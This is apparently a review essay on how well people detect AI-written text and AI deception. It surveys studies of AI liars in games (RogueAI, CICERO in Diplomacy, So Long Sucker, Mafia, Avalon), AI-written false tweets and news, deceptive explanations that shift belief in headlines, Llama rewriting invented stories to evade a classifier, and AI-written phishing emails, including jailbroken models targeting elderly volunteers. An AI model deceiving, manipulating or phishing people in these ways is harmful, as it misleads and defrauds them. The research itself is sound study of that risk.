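These people agreed with one another more often than they would have by chance, so they were not just guessing. They took family topics, contractions and the word "I" as signs of a human writer, but family topics and first-person speech were about equally common in human and AI text. They took grammatical problems and long words as signs of AI, though both were more common in human writing.

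The texts contained some valid signs of AI authorship. Jakesch and colleagues asked a separate group, without mentioning AI, to mark texts that seemed nonsensical or repetitive. A rule that labelled a text as AI if at least a third of its raters had marked it was right 58.8% of the time. People who were asked directly about the source did worse because their other beliefs about AI writing misled them. But 58.8% is still modest, so the errors may reflect weak signs in the texts as well as people's poor use of them.

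The researchers then selected AI texts with the features that people associate with human writers. New participants judged these texts to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for texts that people had written. A machine needs very little intelligence to select text this way, so Jakesch and colleagues regard such results as a sign of human vulnerability. The same explanation fits the Turing tests in which interrogators mistook slang and missing commas for proof that they were talking to a person.

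Readers also have trouble recognizing AI text in discussions among many people. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) took real Reddit discussions and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B write a fake version of each, comment by comment. The models received the original post, the comments generated so far, a target word count and an instruction to behave like Reddit users. Each fake discussion kept the usernames, reply order and approximate length of the real one, so the two versions differed only in what the comments said. Participants saw both versions side by side and had to pick the human one.

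In 1,205 judgments, the 203 participants were right 61% of the time. They did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama (56%), perhaps because Meta's training data included more social media. Bouleimen and colleagues describe the result as passing the Turing test because people were wrong in more than 30% of cases, which is a low bar, since guessing would be wrong in 50%. Longer discussions did not reliably make the task easier. Participants saw between one and 16 comments, and only the eight-comment versions produced significantly more correct answers than a single comment.

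The 58 most successful participants mostly cited style, such as an overly polished tone or a lack of slang. Some noticed that the invented users agreed with each other too much. Several said the AI comments were longer, although the researchers had matched the lengths. Bouleimen and colleagues suspect that the models conveyed less than people did in the same number of words.

Software picks up more signs of AI writing in social media text than readers do. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit from imitations by nine models, most of them small. It was right at least 85% of the time with standard prompts and 70–80% of the time after the researchers tuned the imitations. Toxicity was among the most useful signs on all three platforms, and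 emotional tone also differed. The texts and models differ from those of Bouleimen and colleagues, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) compared people and software more directly in *TURING*, giving both texts from the same collection of ten genres. The 214 people were right about 59% of the time and the two detection tools 88%.

### Practice and experience

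In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found a few readers who had learned to recognize the signs of AI writing without any training. They hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times*, and a model wrote the other half from the same headlines and subtitles. The readers labeled each article as human or AI, marked the passages that influenced their decision and wrote a paragraph explaining it.

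Four readers who did not use language models for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones as AI. Their average d' was only about 0.1, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who regularly used models for writing and editing caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones, for a d' of about 3.2.

These five read four more sets of articles, bringing the total to 300, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. They could identify text by both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they could still identify AI text after it had been paraphrased. For the last set, Russell and colleagues collected the signs of AI writing that the experts had listed and told OpenAI's o1-pro to avoid them. The majority vote was still correct on all 60 articles.

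The experts knew which words models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and noticed formulaic sentences and quotations that all sounded alike. The inexperienced readers took any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than machines, when in fact people made more.

The experiment by Russell and colleagues is strong evidence that some people can identify undisguised and even lightly disguised AI articles, but weak evidence on how many can. They started with five readers, noticed that one was almost perfect, and recruited four more with a similar background. With only nine readers, the experiment can't show whether experience produced the skill or careful readers are drawn to this kind of work. The majority vote also hides one expert's failures. This reader caught at least 86.7% of the AI articles in each of the first three sets, but only 16.7%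 when o1-pro wrote them, and none after o1-pro had received the list of signs to avoid, because the reader had taken contractions and slang as proof of a human writer.

Experts have also done well in other languages. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, asked 19 researchers and practitioners who worked with language models to tell AI text from human text in their native languages. They averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages, with 100% on Russian news but only about 50% on Arabic dialect tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Most of these texts had only one or two judges, but the range suggests that expertise helps only when the text contains enough clues. Tweets are short, and models are trained on a great deal of Wikipedia.

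People can get better at telling AI text from human text if they are told when they are wrong. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, gave 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages, each with one human and one GPT-4o continuation of the same text. Participants who were told the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who were not. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they were most confident, and did worse than chance at the highest confidence level. Feedback largely removed this overconfidence.

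Feedback hadn't helped in the earlier experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, possibly because those models were specially trained to write profiles and left fewer consistent signs to learn. In the Czech experiment, frequent AI users did no better than other participants. This needn't conflict with the results of Russell and colleagues, whose experts used models specifically to write and edit, while some of the inexperienced readers used them only for other tasks. Familiarity with fake news may also help. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants on average couldn't distinguish AI-written from human-written news, but those who reported knowing more about fake news were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35).

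### From finished texts to conversations and lies

None of these judges could ask questions. An interrogator in a Turing test can follow up on an odd answer or type nonsense to see the response, and a skilled one may draw out signs of a machine that a finished text doesn't contain. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) tested judges without this advantage by giving transcripts of Turing test conversations to other people and to AI models. Both groups identified GPT-4 as human more often than they identified real people as human.

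That result also shows that AI judges can fail when a model is trying to pass as a person. GPT-5 was not trying to do this in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, so the 92.5% figure applies to a model writing in its normal style. Two of GPT-5's most revealing habits, careful spelling and dense punctuation, are easy to suppress with a persona prompt. A chatbot told to make typos and write like a bored student might leave far fewer clues for a person or another model.

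The experiment by Zhao and colleagues also contained no lies, since every answer was a correct account of its story. Punctuation can reveal that GPT-5 wrote a message, but GPT-5 may well punctuate true and false statements the same way. Hartwig and Bond found that people struggle to detect human lies mainly because liars show few signs of lying. An experienced reader who recognises every chatbot message might therefore be no better than anyone else at telling which of those messages are false.

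## Games in which people face an AI that may lie

Games are a convenient way for researchers to test whether people can catch an AI's lies. The rules give the AI a reason to lie, people can question it, and everyone learns afterwards who was lying. Lying in a game is also harder than making a single false statement, because the lie has to survive questions, fit what the liar said and did earlier, and help the liar win. But players can also win through good tactics or luck, so the final score can be a poor measure of how well anyone lied.

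### Questioning two AI agents at a science festival

In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) describe a detective game they ran for three days at an Italian science festival. The player reads about a crime, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's own account, and questions two AI suspects. One is guilty and may lie, while the other is innocent and must tell the truth. The player can ask each up to four questions, in any order, and then shuts one off. Neither AI sees the other's conversation.

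Both suspects ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Their prompts stated that the AI judged guilty would be shut off permanently and that their survival depended on convincing the detective. The guilty suspect was allowed, but not required, to lie, so it could tell the truth most of the time and lie only where it mattered. This makes the game harder than the riddle of two guards, one of whom always lies, because no single question exposes the liar.

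Players reached a verdict in 415 sessions and shut off the liar in 235 of them, or 56.6%. If they had all guessed, we would expect about 207.5 correct verdicts, with a standard deviation of about 10.2. The players' total was 2.7 standard deviations above that, and a result that high would occur by chance less than once in a hundred tries. Their true accuracy probably lies between 52% and 61%. Visitors could play more than once, so the sessions may not be fully independent, but players seem to have had a slight ability to spot the liar.

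That ability was about as weak as people's ability to catch human liars. Adjusted for two-way choices, it comes to a d' of about 0.24, the same as Bond and DePaulo's average, even though the players could ask questions and compare the liar with an honest suspect.

Candussio and colleagues could identify the story in 322 sessions. Players were right in 59.9% of the 147 email cases and 55.4% of the 83 cases about stolen bank passwords, but only 46.7% of the 92 cases about a superhero. In the superhero story, the guilty AI plays Omnicron, a villain disguised as the hero Sentinel, and the innocent AI plays the real Sentinel. The guilty AI therefore had to keep up a false identity as well as lie about the facts, and the researchers think this made it harder to catch.

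This explanation is plausible, but the differences between the stories could be due to chance (p = 0.14), and 46.7% of 92 sessions is close to what guessing would produce. The real Sentinel also had secret research to protect, so the honest suspect may have looked more evasive in this story than in the others.

### What the players tried and what they missed

The most common tactic, used in about 65% of sessions, was to ask both suspects nearly the same questions. Players who won did this barely more often than players who lost. Asking more questions didn't help either, since players who asked all eight were right 56.4% of the time.

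Players who accused a suspect directly were right in 50.6% of sessions, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't. An accusation lets the liar give a convincing denial, and a player who makes one may already have stopped looking for other evidence. Players who asked about facts such as timestamps and access logs were right in 52.8% of sessions, compared with 59.5% for those who didn't. Both suspects knew the shared facts of the case, so these questions may not have helped players tell them apart. The difference for accusations has borderline statistical significance, and the difference for factual questions could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that these tactics didn't help than that they did harm.

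The liar used a hedge such as "perhaps" or "I don't remember" in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the honest suspect. It also asked the detective three times as many questions (0.36 per answer against 0.12) and gave slightly shorter answers. Candussio and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to these signs and the use of ellipses, and the regression identified the liar in 75.6% of sessions. The answers therefore contained considerably more information about who was lying than the players used.

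However, the comparison favours the classifier. Like the statistical model of Zhao and colleagues, it learned from labelled examples, while a first-time player had none. For each verdict, it could draw on about 330 other sessions with the same model, prompts and stories. It also received a list of what to count, whereas the players had to work out that counting questions might be useful.

The cruder rule of always choosing the suspect that wrote fewer words was right 60.8% of the time, only about four percentage points better than the players, and even this rule requires knowing that the liar writes less. A fairer test would let people play dozens of games with feedback, or give the transcripts to an AI judge that had seen no examples. Feedback might help here, since it helped the Czech readers learn to recognise AI text.

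Some of the liar's habits also came from its instructions. In all three stories, its prompt included an instruction to divert the conversation if the detective asked a particular question, such as how it had sent the email, and asking a question back is an obvious way to do that. A model that had to invent its own strategy might show different signs of lying, or fewer.

### How CICERO won at *Diplomacy*

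A lie in RogueAI only has to last for a few answers, but in *Diplomacy* it has to improve the liar's position on the board. Seven players control the European powers on the eve of the First World War, negotiate with one another, and then submit their moves. They need allies to make progress, but only one of them can win, and nothing forces them to keep a promise. Meta's AI system CICERO played in an online league in 2022, where it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

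Park and colleagues use CICERO as a leading example of AI deception. Besides the invented girlfriend, they describe a game in which CICERO, playing France, made a commitment it never intended to keep, and another in which it attacked Russia after agreeing not to. These examples show that CICERO could mislead people, despite Meta's efforts to make it honest. They don't show how often it misled them or whether it won by doing so.

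*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of CICERO. Before each round of negotiation, the people entered the moves they planned to make, and the researchers took CICERO's plans from its records. They could then compare what each player planned, promised and did. A player counted as persuaded if they made a move that someone had suggested and that was not in their original plan.

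CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. It held almost 60% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if it had played only as well as the people. It also ended with more territory on average. It was much less persuasive than the human players. People followed 10.9% of its suggestions, compared with 21.1% of those from other people. About 0.8% of its messages to people contained a promise it later broke, compared with 1.5% of messages between people. The promise figures are rough, because about half of the cases that the researchers' software flagged as broken promises were false alarms.

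The researchers also had copies of CICERO play 180 games among themselves, with some copies unable to send messages. Sending messages made little difference to how much territory a copy won, and the country it played mattered about 14 times as much. CICERO seems to have won mainly because it moved its pieces very well.

CICERO may have been less persuasive partly because these players distrusted machines. They knew that some of their opponents were programs, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which. They suspected 14.4% of CICERO's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from people, although CICERO broke its word less often than people did. In Meta's original experiment, nobody told the players in advance that they might be facing a program.

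The people in these games were also very bad at catching one another's lies. They marked 45 of their own messages to other people as lies, and the recipients recognised five. Recipients suspected about 7% of all human messages, and guessing at random at that rate would have caught about three of the lies.

### A betrayal game that people nearly always won

CICERO beat people without being especially good at deception. An AI can also lose badly for reasons unrelated to whether people believe its lies. John Nash and three other game theorists designed the four-player game *So Long Sucker* in 1950 so that nobody can win without betraying an ally. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a research page about a public version of the game, reports 605 completed games from early 2026 in which one person faced three AI players. The person won 535 games (88.4%), whereas four equally good players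 would each win 25%.

The AI players had looked much more capable against one another, so success at deceiving other models is evidently a poor guide to success against people. Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 70% of the longest AI-only games, partly by offering to keep other players' chips safe in an "alliance bank" and later declaring the bank closed. It won only 3.7% of the games that included a person. Around the same time, in January 2026, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* ranked it among the top two models at *Werewolf*, another game of hidden identities.

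The research page attributes people's 88.4% win rate to the AI players attacking one another, not to people seeing through their lies. When an AI player captured a pile and could eliminate someone's chips, it chose another AI's 86% of the time, compared with about 67% if it had chosen at random among its three opponents. The person could wait while the AI players weakened each other, then finish off the survivors.

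The AI players also rarely used the "alliance bank" trick that had worked so well before, mentioning the bank only seven times in 607 games against people. The page counts 1,245 manipulative phrases in those games, of which 1,000 were "as promised". The count doesn't show how many of the statements were false, and nobody recorded whether players believed them, so the games can't show how often a lie worked.

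Visitors completed only about a tenth of the games they opened, so the people who finished may also have been unusual. According to the page, players did not quit because they were losing, since the person had already been eliminated in just 0.7% of the abandoned games. But in 98% of the abandoned games nobody had been eliminated yet, so that figure would not include players who gave up when they fell behind. Even so, it would take a great many uncounted losses to bring 88.4% down to 25%.

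More deliberation didn't seem to help the AI players. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, wrote 21,040 private notes about its strategy and won 3.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote two and won 2.1%. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, a thesis on the game *Secret Hitler*, likewise found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor a memory improved the models' play. With these aids, models on the side that has to hide its identity did up to 23.2% worse. All of these models are far weaker than the best ones at the end of 2026, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

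### Mafia, Werewolf and Avalon

In a hidden-role game, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and have to pass as ordinary members of the group. In *Mafia* and *Werewolf*, the hostile players kill someone each night, and the group votes each day on whom to throw out. In *Avalon*, the hostile players try to get chosen for missions so they can sabotage them. Lying is central only to the hostile team's play.

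Some researchers have compared AI and human liars in separate games. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had copies of GPT-4o play 35 games of *Mafia* and asked GPT-4-Turbo to name the two mafia members from the transcripts. GPT-4-Turbo correctly named at least one of them 52.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for 28 games between people. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceived better. However, the gap is small, and guessing would have scored about 38% on the AI games and 40% on the human ones. The conversations were also very different, since the AI players wrote about 110 words per message and the people about six. No people played in the AI games, so the study can't show how well GPT-4o would deceive a person.

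*Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) reports 21 games of *Mafia* in which one player was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that had to decide when to speak as well as what to write. The 64 human participants knew that one player was an AI but not which. The model won about as often as the people did, both as an ordinary player and as a member of the mafia. But it was probably in the mafia in only five or six games, and because the mafia had two or three members, a human partner may have been responsible for some of its wins in that role.

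After each game, players correctly named the AI in 59.6% of their answers. A typical game had nearly eight players, so someone guessing among the others would be right only about 15% of the time. People were quite good at spotting the AI, although Eckhaus and colleagues take the 59.6% as a sign that they struggled. Recognising the AI didn't tell the other players which team it was on, and it still won a fair share of games.

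Training a model to influence other players may make it more effective. In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to rewrite an AI player's messages before it sent them. The training rewarded versions that another language model estimated were more likely to draw a desired reply from the next player. Sixteen volunteers then played five games of *Werewolf* each, always as the only person among six AI players. The best AI player with rewritten messages won 44.1% of its games, compared with 40% for the people and 20.7% for a model with ordinary prompting. It also drew the fewest votes from the human players.

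With only 80 games, the difference between 44.1% and 40% means little. Rewriting alone raised the player with ordinary prompts from 20.7% to 28.8%, and most of the best player's advantage came from a separate method for choosing its strategy. Five of the seven roles in this version are on the honest side, so many of these wins required persuasion but no deception.

In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) reversed the roles and had AI players try to identify human liars. In each of 30 games of *Avalon*, two people formed the hostile team against three AI players and one other person. The participants did not know that any of the players were AIs. The AI players' team won four of 15 games when they used OpenAI's o4-mini, and ten of 15 when they used a hybrid system, in which a language model handled the conversation and a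 separate program calculated how likely each player was to be hostile.

The hybrid system remained less certain about which people were lying than about which AI players were, and Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people are the better liars. The scores only partly support this, because the human liars did better than one AI team but worse than another. The hybrid system's teams won 90% of their games against hostile teams run by o4-mini, 67% against people, and 45% against a model prompted to consider the game from its opponents' point of view. The comparison is loose because the honest side included a person only in the games against people.

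The most direct comparison comes from *Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton thesis in which people played *Avalon* against hostile teams of two people, two AI players or one of each. Teams with an AI player did far worse than teams of two people, and the mixed teams did especially badly. Similarly, the AI players in *So Long Sucker* could have beaten the person by working together but mostly attacked one another. A hostile player in *Avalon* has to keep its story consistent with its votes, its missions and what its partner tells the others, so a model that writes one convincing denial can still expose itself or its partner a few moves later.

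## Written falsehoods and fake messages read without a conversation

The writer of a false post or a scam email only has to convince someone once, unlike a liar in *Avalon*. The reader can't question the writer and may spend less than half a minute on the text.

Readers may fail to notice that an AI wrote a text, believe something false in it, or act on it, for example by sharing a post or clicking a link. They can make one of these mistakes without making the others. Someone may think a person wrote an AI-written post about vaccines but still recognize that its claim is false, or may believe a false explanation despite knowing that an AI wrote it. Researchers often measure one of these mistakes and draw conclusions about another.

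### GPT-3's posts on health and science

*AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) reports an early experiment with GPT-3, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. The researchers collected 110 tweets by real users and had GPT-3 write another 110. Half of each set was false, and the topics included vaccine safety, climate change, homeopathy for cancer and the flat Earth. In an online quiz, 697 people judged separately whether tweets were true and whether a person or an AI had written them.

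| Tweets | Correctly judged true or false | Taken for human-written |
|---|---|---|
| True, by Twitter users | 72% | 67% |
| True, by GPT-3 | 84% | 66% |
| False, by Twitter users | 92% | 60% |
| False, by GPT-3 | 89% | 60% |

People could not tell GPT-3's tweets from tweets written by humans, and judged about 63% of each to be human. They still recognised about nine in ten of the false tweets as false.

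People failed to recognize 11% of GPT-3's false tweets as false, compared with 8% of those by real users, a small but statistically reliable difference. They were also more likely to believe GPT-3's true tweets, so its tweets were more believable whether true or false. If anything, people were slightly better at telling true from false in GPT-3's tweets. Their sensitivity to the difference (d'), calculated roughly from these averages, was about 2.2 for GPT-3's tweets and 2.0 for the users'. Spitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's text was easier to read.

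Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the 89%. Most people already have a view on whether the Earth is flat, so they could judge many of the tweets from memory, and they would probably do worse on unfamiliar claims. The human competition was also weak, because the researchers found the tweets by searching Twitter rather than having a skilled propagandist write falsehoods.

### Fake news from later models

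Later experiments used news articles instead of tweets. In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), participants rated how much they trusted fake articles about climate change, gender and vaccines, some written by an AI and some by people. They trusted the AI's anti-vaccine articles more than the human-written ones, but otherwise trusted both equally. Since every article was fake, the ratings can't show whether participants would have trusted true articles more.

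*A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) shows how misleading that omission can be. The researchers mixed true news with fake news about South Africa written by GPT-4o. South African participants were better than the others at recognising the true stories but worse at spotting the fakes, and the researchers attributed both results to greater trust. If they had shown only fakes, they might have concluded that knowing a country makes people worse at judging news about it.

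The participants in *Can Humans Tell?* couldn't distinguish AI-written news from human-written news. They also rated on a separate slider whether each fragment was genuine, and their ratings of the AI and human fragments again overlapped almost completely. They found text from small models such as Gemma 7B no more machine-like than text from GPT-4o, which suggests that it takes little skill to pass for a news writer in a short fragment.

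This experiment deserves less weight than one with 1,054 participants normally would. About 98% of the fragments came from AI models, so only around 46 of the 2,318 reported judgments were of human writing. The totals are also inconsistent, because if everyone judged at least five fragments, as the paper reports, there should be more than 5,000 judgments.

These results differ little from those of 2023. GPT-3 was already about as good as human writers at short falsehoods, and so are later models. This may not apply to the best models of 2026, since the newest model in *Can Humans Tell?* dates from 2024. Greater writing skill may also make little difference in short texts on well-known topics.

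### Explanations that argue for false headlines

An AI can also mislead people by vouching for a falsehood that someone else wrote. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. In their experiment, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's assessment, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their rating. About half of the participants saw only a verdict, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while the others also saw a reason.

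One false headline was that the health organisation Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". In its deceptive explanation, the AI called this true and added that the organisation was launching a nationwide bus tour. Participants knew that an AI had written the assessments, but learned only afterwards that some were deceptive.

On a scale spanning four points, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. Belief in true headlines changed more, falling by 1.72 points with the wrong verdict alone and by another 0.72 with the explanation, a total of 2.44.

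About 70% of the effect came from the bare verdict, for false and true headlines alike. A program that printed TRUE or FALSE at random could produce that part, because it depends on people's willingness to defer to what looks like a fact-checker. Only the remaining 30% or so came from GPT-3's explanations. Danry and colleagues generated several of these for each headline, used software to pick out the best, and then checked them by hand.

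Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may benefit from novelty and emotional content, as fake news does. A simpler possibility is that many participants already leaned towards the right answer. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point but down by three, so a deceptive explanation can change the rating more. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, which is another reason for caution.

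People who did well on a test of resisting their first intuition were no better protected. But readers believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation would not have supported the verdict even if it were true. Knowledge may even have made people more susceptible. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reports that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

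The earlier version also covers trivia questions, and one of its examples is mislabelled. It lists as true the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black, and as deceptive the explanation that it is bright orange. Flight recorders are bright orange, so participants who accepted the "deceptive" explanation were right. The 2025 findings do not include the trivia results.

The study had no human-written explanations for comparison, and Danry and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether those would have the same effect. A current model could probably write more persuasive explanations than GPT-3. To measure how much more persuasive, researchers would need to test the bare verdict again, since otherwise they would credit the model's writing with the 70% that the verdict achieves alone.

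### Rewriting lies so that they pass as true

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked both people and a language model to rewrite short autobiographical stories. They had to make true stories seem made up and made-up stories seem true, while keeping the meaning and approximate length.

The judge was a classifier, a program trained on 4,542 similar stories to tell real memories from invented ones. Its accuracy was about 78%. Each writer could make up to ten attempts, and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence score after each one. The final comparison covers 223 people recruited online and 278 runs of Meta's Llama 3.3.

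Llama got 90.6% of the invented stories past the classifier, compared with 52.7% for people. But when trying to make a true story look invented, Llama succeeded only 4.2% of the time, compared with 52.2% for people.

The second result changes how we should read the first. Llama made much the same changes whether it was supposed to make a story sound truthful or deceptive. It added sensory and contextual detail and cut words about thinking, both of which research on lying associates with truthful accounts. People changed these features in opposite directions depending on the goal. Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people have a working idea of what distinguishes lies from truths and that the model lacks one. Llama could therefore do very well at disguising lies without understanding them, because its revisions sound truthful whatever the goal.

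The researchers checked this by asking Llama to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning deception. That got 35.4% of the invented stories past the classifier, compared with 53.8% on the first attempt when Llama was told to make them seem true. The instruction to make them seem true therefore helped, but ordinary paraphrasing would account for about two thirds of Llama's success on the first attempt.

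It isn't clear that a better model would do better at this. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and the researchers chose it because it beat two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3. Picking the best of three models tilts the comparison against the people, who were ordinary online workers, not practised liars. But the researchers dropped the 70 human rewrites that strayed furthest from the original stories, and didn't need to drop any of Llama's for this reason.

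That experiment didn't test whether the rewritten stories sounded true to people, but three of the same researchers had tested this earlier. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025), 981 people rated stories from the same collection either for truthfulness, from 0 (completely deceptive) to 10 (completely truthful), or only for how detailed they were.

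Even before the rewriting, people who rated the stories for truthfulness could not tell invented ones from true ones, giving them average ratings of 6.13 and 6.00. After GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the invented stories, readers rated them as slightly more truthful than the true ones, with averages of 6.34 and 5.88.

Readers did better when they rated only how detailed each story was. True stories scored half a point higher than invented ones, a small but reliable difference. The difference was no longer reliable when GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten the invented stories.

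In a second experiment, all 302 participants rated how detailed the stories were. GPT-4o rewrote each invented story twice, once to fool a human reader and once to fool a classifier based on the words and phrases in a story.

| GPT-4o's target | How much more detailed people found the true stories | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.06 points | 63% |
| Classifier | 0.54 points | 51% |

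The classifier had been right 64% of the time on the original stories. When the stories were rewritten to fool people, people's ratings no longer separated true stories from false ones, but the classifier did almost as well as before. Rewriting them to fool the classifier reduced it to guessing, though people could still tell true from false. Pfründer and colleagues used a more sophisticated classifier, but their 90.6% still can't be used to estimate how many of Llama's stories would fool a person. Kleinberg and colleagues used human judges but no human rewriters, so we also don't know whether a model disguises a lie from people better than a person does.

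### Clicking on links in scam emails

Phishing emails pretend to come from a trustworthy sender to get the recipient to click a link or hand over information. Researchers can send harmless imitations and count the clicks to measure behaviour rather than opinion. The table shows the share of recipients who clicked in two trials, reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) and *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024).

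| Emails | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic scam emails | 19–28% | 12% |
| Written by AI | 30–44% | 54% |
| Written by human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

In one year, AI went from well behind the human experts to level with them, partly because the experts' result fell. The result for generic emails fell too, so the two trials evidently differed in their recipients or messages. The AI's position relative to the other groups is therefore more informative than its rise from 30–44% to 54%.

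The equal click rates of 54% in the 2024 trial don't show that the AI and the experts wrote equally well. The trial had only 101 participants, most of them students or others with university ties, in four groups of about 25. In a group that small, a 54% click rate is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 72%, so the AI could have been considerably better or worse than the experts. The AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also tailored each message to its recipient, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group.

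The AI's emails had a 54% click rate, four and a half times the control group's 12%, so Heiding and colleagues describe them as 350% more successful. The control email was adapted from ordinary spam, which is a reasonable baseline for what fills people's inboxes but doesn't show how well a competent human could do.

A much larger trial at an American university provides better evidence that AI can match human writers. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested emails on the university's workforce of about 9,000. In lateral phishing, the message appears to come from inside the organisation, for example from a supervisor's account. Emails written by a language model were as effective overall as those written by communications professionals, and significantly more effective when they referred to current events. Student workers were the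 most likely to click and to enter their login details.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link. Emails by Meta's AI drew eight of the clicks, Grok's drew three and Claude's drew one. DeepSeek's and GPT's drew none. With so few clicks, the differences between the models could be due to chance.

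The 11% isn't good evidence that older people are harder to fool than students, because the two groups received different emails. The older volunteers also knew they were in a study about email and received up to three messages within a few days. Heiding and Lermen think this may have made them more cautious than usual. No group received human-written or generic emails, so the trial can't show whether the AI's writing made any difference.

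### What a click shows about belief

A click is stronger evidence than a survey answer that the recipient believed the email, but it isn't proof. Some people click out of curiosity or habit, and others believe a message but don't respond. In the 2024 trial, only 60 of the 101 participants either clicked or claimed their reward for taking part within a week, so some of the rest may not have read their email. Counting only people who saw the message would raise the click rates.

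The participants had also agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so it was fairly sensible to click on one that matched their interests. None of the four groups received a genuine offer, which is the same problem as showing readers only fake news. If 54% of people had clicked on a real invitation to join a research project, the result for the AI's emails would show that people click on interesting invitations, not that they are bad at recognising scams.

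Entering a password is a clearer sign than clicking that someone has trusted a message. Bethany and colleagues recorded the two separately, and sent a questionnaire to 34 employees who had entered their passwords. The main reasons for responding were who the sender appeared to be, how relevant the message seemed and how urgent it was. The first two involve false beliefs about the sender and the purpose of the email. Whether an AI wrote the email hardly matters, because an employee who correctly guesses that a chatbot was used may still believe that a supervisor sent it.

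In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants read phishing emails they knew were simulated and said what they would do. The researchers state that choosing to open a link was a hypothetical answer, not an actual click. People who are thinking about phishing may choose more carefully than people clearing an inbox, or they may be more willing to open links because nothing can go wrong.

Belief is an equally unreliable predictor of whether people will spread a falsehood. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) compares people's survey answers with those language models gave when simulating them. Belief in misinformation and willingness to share it rose almost together in the simulations but were much more loosely connected among real people. A deceptive explanation that raises belief in a headline by a point may therefore lead to many more shares or hardly any, so researchers would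 have to count the shares to measure its effect on them.

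## Talking people into wrong answers and false beliefs

In a chat, unlike in a fake post or a scam email, an AI can respond to people's doubts and keep arguing. Two sets of experiments directly compared honest and deceptive persuasion by having models argue for the truth on some questions or with some people, and for a falsehood in the other cases.

### A quiz with a persuader who might be lying

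In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 Americans took an online quiz of ten two-choice questions. 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, so almost everyone who had a persuader heard both honest and deceptive arguments from the same one.

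Some of the questions were true-or-false trivia. Others offered the right answer and an invented one, such as Neil Armstrong and "Lassie Armstrong" for the first person on the moon. The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Persuaders saw the right answers to the first two kinds. Nobody knew the answers to the forecasts, so persuaders saw the recent trend instead, and arguing for the trend counted as honest.

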